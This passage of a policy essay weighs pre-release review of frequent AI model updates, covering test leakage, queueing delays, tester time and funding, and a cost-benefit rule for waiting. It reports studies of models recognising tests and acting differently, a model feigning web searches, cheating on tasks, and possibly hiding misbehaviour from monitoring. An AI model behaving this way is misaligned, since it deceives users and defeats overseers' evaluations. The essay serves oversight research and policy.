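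An overall leakage limit can also miss large changes in a small group of questions. A retrained medicine classifier could reverse its decision on every question about overdoses and still meet a 5% limit, if such questions were a small share of the traffic outside the declared region. When Usama and Qadir edited facts in Qwen, overall leakage was only 5.3%, but the update changed about 90% of the answers to questions closely related to the edited facts. The plan would need a separate, much stricter limit for questions about overdoses.

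A leakage certificate also doesn't show whether the changes inside the region were improvements. The developer would still need a test with correct answers for that.

Certified limits add up over repeated updates. If each update may change 5% of decisions outside its region, the combined limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer restricts anything. A company that updated weekly would reach that point in less than five months. Comparing the latest version directly with the original gives a tighter limit. After four anchored updates in a row, Qwen had changed 4.3% of its original decisions outside all the declared regions. Adding the four certified limits gave a combined limit of 12.0%, while a direct comparison gave 5.2%.

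### Tuning to known tests

A developer can get a bad update past a test by submitting enough versions. Suppose it trains twenty versions that should all fail, and the test wrongly passes such versions 5% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Usama and Qadir correct for this by dividing the permitted error among the versions. A regulator could do the same only if it knew how many versions the developer had tried.

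Reusing the same questions creates a further problem. Once test results have decided which version to release, the next model builds on that version and so also depends on those questions. Usama and Qadir's guarantee then requires either fresh questions or a much stricter test. With four candidates for each update, the permitted error at the tenth update must be divided by 4¹⁰, or about a million, so fresh questions are more practical. Balachandran also warns that repeated use exhausts a fixed test set.

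OpenAI researchers have tried a method that can draw fresh questions for every release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the cases of misbehaviour. They compared forecasts based on these counts with forecasts based on a known set of difficult prompts, on which earlier models had misbehaved. For types of prohibited content whose frequency later changed by at least half, the forecasts from real conversations got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those from the difficult prompts.

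The comparison shows that a better score on a known test can be a poor guide to what users will experience. It doesn't prove that OpenAI tuned its models to the difficult prompts, which were unrepresentative to begin with. A regulator could draw a new sample of conversations for each update and keep it secret until the developer had submitted the final version.

Replay has weaknesses too. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web, and it did so 21 times as often as the replay had predicted. Overall, the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. Since most weekly updates change less than a new model does, replay may add little in a typical week.

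It also depends on private conversations. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. An outside auditor could therefore predict better than chance, but would learn much more from the company's recent traffic.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it can tell that somebody is testing it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best.

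Conventional tests can be even easier for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from such tests as tests, but labelled only 5.4% of real conversations that way. It recognised the tests from cues such as exam-style questions. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to the rate for real ones, which is another reason to use replay.

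Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) gave models control of simulated robots. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning showed that it suspected a test, 24% of its attempts at hazardous tasks were unsafe, compared with 39% otherwise. The difference may partly reflect which tasks aroused suspicion. In one case the model noted that it was probably in a test where it should refuse, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

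*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that directly added or removed models' suspicion that they were being tested. This changed how often models took covert actions in one experiment, but had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models in another. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading their reasoning isn't a complete check for this suspicion.

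An updated model may be better than the old one at spotting tests. It could then appear safer in a comparison even if its behaviour with users hadn't improved. Training can change this tendency a great deal. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. Testers should therefore measure test recognition in both versions and distrust a safety gain that comes with a large rise in test recognition.

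*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable. A filing rule should let evaluators report a test as inconclusive, because an uninformative test could count as a pass if the only options are pass and fail.

Testers can sometimes suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A regulator would need access to the model's weights to do this.

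### Rare but severe behaviour

Most safety tests ask each question once or a few times, although a model can give a different answer each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

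Sampling every question 10,000 times takes too much computation for a weekly test, so the researchers made harmful answers more common and corrected for it. They weakened the model's refusals by adjusting its internal activity, then weighted each answer. If the adjusted model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of one. The method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as sampling the original model directly, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Like suppressing test recognition, it requires access to the model's internals.

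*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates rare behaviour without that access, but its main results concern prompts that make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources, which is much easier to measure than help with a weapon. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

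Replaying real conversations doesn't solve the problem either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including it, but a service with a billion conversations a day would produce about a hundred such failures daily. For updates that loosen safeguards against catastrophic misuse, an AI regulator could follow FDA's advice on software faults and consider only how severe the harm could be. It would then require a fresh review even if the tests found no failures.

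## When is it worth making an update wait?

A developer that updates its model every week keeps working while it waits for a fresh review. By the end of a 30-day review, it has four newer versions ready. After 67 days, the average for US car insurance filings, it has nine. It may therefore no longer want to release the version that the regulator has just cleared.

### How reviews pile up

An update waits for the filings ahead of it as well as for its own review. The standard single-server queue, a basic model in operations research, assumes one team that reviews filings one at a time. Updates arrive at random, at an average of λ a week, and the team can finish an average of μ a week. The mean time from filing to clearance, in weeks, is

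$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If one update arrives a week on average and the team can review 1.25 a week, the mean time from submission to decision is 1/(1.25 − 1), or four weeks. The review takes 0.8 of a week, and the update waits in line for the other 3.2. If the team can review only 1.05 a week, the mean time is twenty weeks. At exactly one a week, the backlog has no stable level, because the team can't use idle hours from a quiet week to catch up in a busy one.

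If packages arrive every Monday and only the length of the reviews varies, the mean waits fall to about two and ten weeks. Either way, a little spare capacity shortens the wait considerably. In the standard model, raising capacity by 19%, from 1.05 reviews a week to 1.25, cuts the wait by 80%. If a legislature funds a regulator only for its average workload, long delays will follow.

A 30-day deemer period would cap the wait. But with the slower team, about one filing in seven would take effect before anyone started reading it, even if the team skipped expired filings to save time.

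Developers can shorten the wait by batching their updates, but only when reviewers can share work between changes. Suppose the developer facing the slower team files four weeks of changes as one package, so that each change waits an average of a week and a half for the package to fill. If the package takes only twice as long to review as a single update, because the team runs many of the same tests once, the average change clears review about five weeks after it is ready, instead of twenty. If the package takes four times as long, the average wait rises to more than eighty weeks.

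Prior approval gives every developer a reason to bundle updates into larger, rarer releases. If each update has a 1% chance of being bad, a package of twelve has about an 11% chance of containing at least one bad update, and rejecting the package over one bad update also delays the other eleven. Faults that arise from a combination of changes, like the one in GPT-4o, are also harder to trace in a large package.

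A second government's review can lengthen the wait. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that in September the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The British testers regained access after 17 days. A 30-day American review followed by a British one of 20 business days (28 calendar days) would take 58 days, compared with 30 if both started together.

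### How long do evaluations take now?

Outside testers usually get much less time than these examples assume. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. miclchen used Claude to collect them, then checked and corrected some of the entries. The table gives a selection. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and the AI Security Institute is the British government's testing body.

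| Model | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

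Many companies don't disclose how long testers had, so these cases may not be typical. All of them were launches of new models, and testers would presumably get less time for a weekly update.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities and rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. The 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice would allow more thorough work, but the developer may change the model substantially in the meantime, so the findings may describe a version that nobody will use.

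More time doesn't solve every problem. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust, though other evidence persuaded it that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also warned that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from the developer's monitoring, and that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not rule this out without deep access to internal systems.

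Computing costs also limit testers. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a British institute's view that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable of hacking than it is.

The institute has the most resources of any government tester with public figures. It has £66 million a year, and by March 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT (2026)). That is little more than one model a month since it was created in November 2023. Ten companies that each released an update every week would produce about 43 updates a month. The institute does much besides testing launches, and a small update should take less work to check than a new model, but it could hardly review all 43 in depth.

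CAISI, its American counterpart, is much smaller. The government has renamed it CAISSI, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year and has no permanent leader. The think tank IFP says Sexton's figure of $15 million includes part of a loan, and estimates the full cost of a technical employee at $350,000. At that rate, even $15 million would pay for only about 43 people and no computing. IFP thinks the centre needs $26 million a year for basic work and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a House bill would have raised its funding to only $20 million, the most that a spending ceiling allowed.

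Money may not be enough to fill the posts. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute pays up to £145,000 below senior level, and that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

Regulators could make better use of their experts by placing them inside companies, where they would not have to relearn the same systems for every release. METR piloted the first such arrangement in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). It's too early to know how much review time this saves.

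### A rule for when waiting pays

The following rule is an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented. Waiting pays when

$$c \times p \times (h \times D + K) > b \times W$$

The left side is the expected harm a review would prevent, and the right side is the benefit users lose during the wait.

- *c* is the share of bad updates that the review catches.
- *p* is the chance that an update is bad.
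- *h* is the harm a bad update does each week, and *D* is the number of weeks until rollback.
- *K* is the harm that a bad update does and nobody can undo, beyond the weekly harm already counted in *h*.
- *b* is the weekly benefit of the update, and *W* is the wait in weeks.

In this example, one unit is a week's benefit from an ordinary update, so *b* = 1. One update in a hundred is bad, and the review catches half of the bad ones. A bad update does 20 units of harm a week, and the developer rolls it back after a week. A four-week wait loses 4 units of benefit and prevents an expected 0.005 × (20 + *K*) units of harm. The wait is therefore worthwhile only if *K*, the irreversible harm from a bad update, exceeds 780 units, or fifteen years of benefit from an ordinary update.

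The table shows how large *K* must be when the chance of a bad update and the length of the wait change.

| Chance that the update is bad | 1-week wait | 4-week wait | 20-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 780 | 3,980 |
| 5% | 20 | 140 | 780 |
| 20% | Pays even if *K* is zero | 20 | 180 |

A twenty-week wait for an update with a 5% chance of being bad has to meet the same threshold as a four-week wait for an update with a 1% chance. So even if a regulator correctly picks out the riskier updates, a backlog can cancel the whole advantage by making them wait longer.

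A longer review should catch more faults, so *c* and *W* rise together. Suppose a one-week review catches 30% of bad updates and a four-week review catches 50%. At *K* = 1,000, both are better than no review. The four-week review prevents 5.1 units of harm and loses 4 to delay, for a net gain of 1.1. The one-week review prevents 3.1 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2.1. The extra three weeks are worthwhile only if *K* exceeds 1,480. A regulator that compared the four-week review only with no review would miss the better option.

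When rolling back an update stops the harm, fast rollback is a good substitute for making the update wait. Halving the time between release and rollback prevents as much of this harm as a review that catches half of bad updates, without delaying good ones. Noticing the fault usually takes up most of that time, so monitoring matters more than how quickly the developer can switch versions. For example, OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update had been out for three days before the company began the rollback, which took about a day.

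Neither faster rollback nor better monitoring reduces *K*, which includes harm such as a working exploit that an attacker has saved.

The weakest input is *p*, which can't be determined from the known incidents. The rule also adds up benefits and harms that fall on different people, and a legislature might reasonably give more weight to losses among people who never used the model. It leaves out a possible benefit of review as well, since a developer that expects one may test more carefully beforehand, which would lower *p* for every update.

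### Four updates

The next table applies the rule to four cases. Each starts from the values above (*c* = 0.5, *p* = 0.01, *h* = 20, *D* = 1, *b* = 1, *W* = 4) with *K* = 20, and changes at most one of them.

| Update | Changed input | Harm prevented by waiting | Benefit lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tone change in a chatbot | None | 0.2 | 4 |
| An urgent security fix | *b* = 50 | 0.2 | 200 |
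| A jump in cyber or biological capability | *K* = 100,000 | 500 | 4 |
| Released open weights | *D* = 104 | 10.5 | 4 |

For a tone change, the loss from waiting is twenty times the loss it prevents. A tone change can do lasting harm, for example by making a chatbot encourage people to act on impulse, but a four-week review would be worthwhile only if at least one in five such changes were bad.

A gradual release is easier to justify. Suppose the developer limits the change to 1% of users for the first week, and any fault shows up by then. The other users lose a week of benefit, and a bad update does a hundredth of the damage. This is worthwhile if more than about one change in forty is bad. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a more general case for such limits. In its model, a company learns about a technology's effects both by using it more widely and by waiting.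 The paper shows that when a regulator doesn't know how the company learns or what the company wants, its best guarantee comes from capping how fast use may grow and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The result is theoretical and doesn't supply a percentage for the first week.

When an update is an **urgent security fix**, each week of delay prolongs the harm the old version is doing. With *b* = 50, a four-week wait would be worthwhile only if *K* reached about 40,000. Even a one-day check that caught half of bad fixes would need a *K* of about 1,400. Attackers can also work much faster than a review. The New York Times reports that testers at the British institute broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

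The developer should still file the fix promptly. The exemption should cover only the fix, because otherwise a developer with an update awaiting approval could add a security patch to it and release the whole package without waiting.

**A jump in capability.** If a bad release could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon, the result depends almost entirely on *K*. With *K* at 100,000, a four-week wait is worthwhile even if the chance of a bad release is only one in 12,500. It would also be worthwhile if reviewers caught just one bad release in twenty, although their approval would then be poor evidence that the model was safe. But nobody can measure *K*, and someone who put it at 500 would release the model at once.

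*K* also depends on what others can already download, since only the extra harm counts. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Holding back a closed model therefore gives defenders a few months at most before attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere, and less as the gap narrows.

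Defenders can use the delay to repair their software only if they have the model. Sexton proposes giving first access to those who protect critical infrastructure, which would add a benefit that the rule leaves out.

**Open weights.** Releasing a corrected version doesn't remove copies of the faulty one, so the weekly harm continues until the faulty model is too old to be useful. If that takes two years, a four-week wait prevents 10.5 units of harm and causes a loss of 4. Even if *K* were zero, the wait would be worthwhile if the faulty model stayed in use for more than about 40 weeks. Two years at the full rate is a pessimistic assumption, because the harm would probably shrink as better models appeared.

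The review also has to cover how other people could modify the model. Users can retrain open-weight models to remove refusals, so *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes letting evaluators retrain such models themselves as especially valuable. Testing the model as its developer ships it would reveal little about the version an attacker would use.

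A national waiting rule can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights abroad. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an American assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, but the US government had no power to make Z.ai wait for the assessment.
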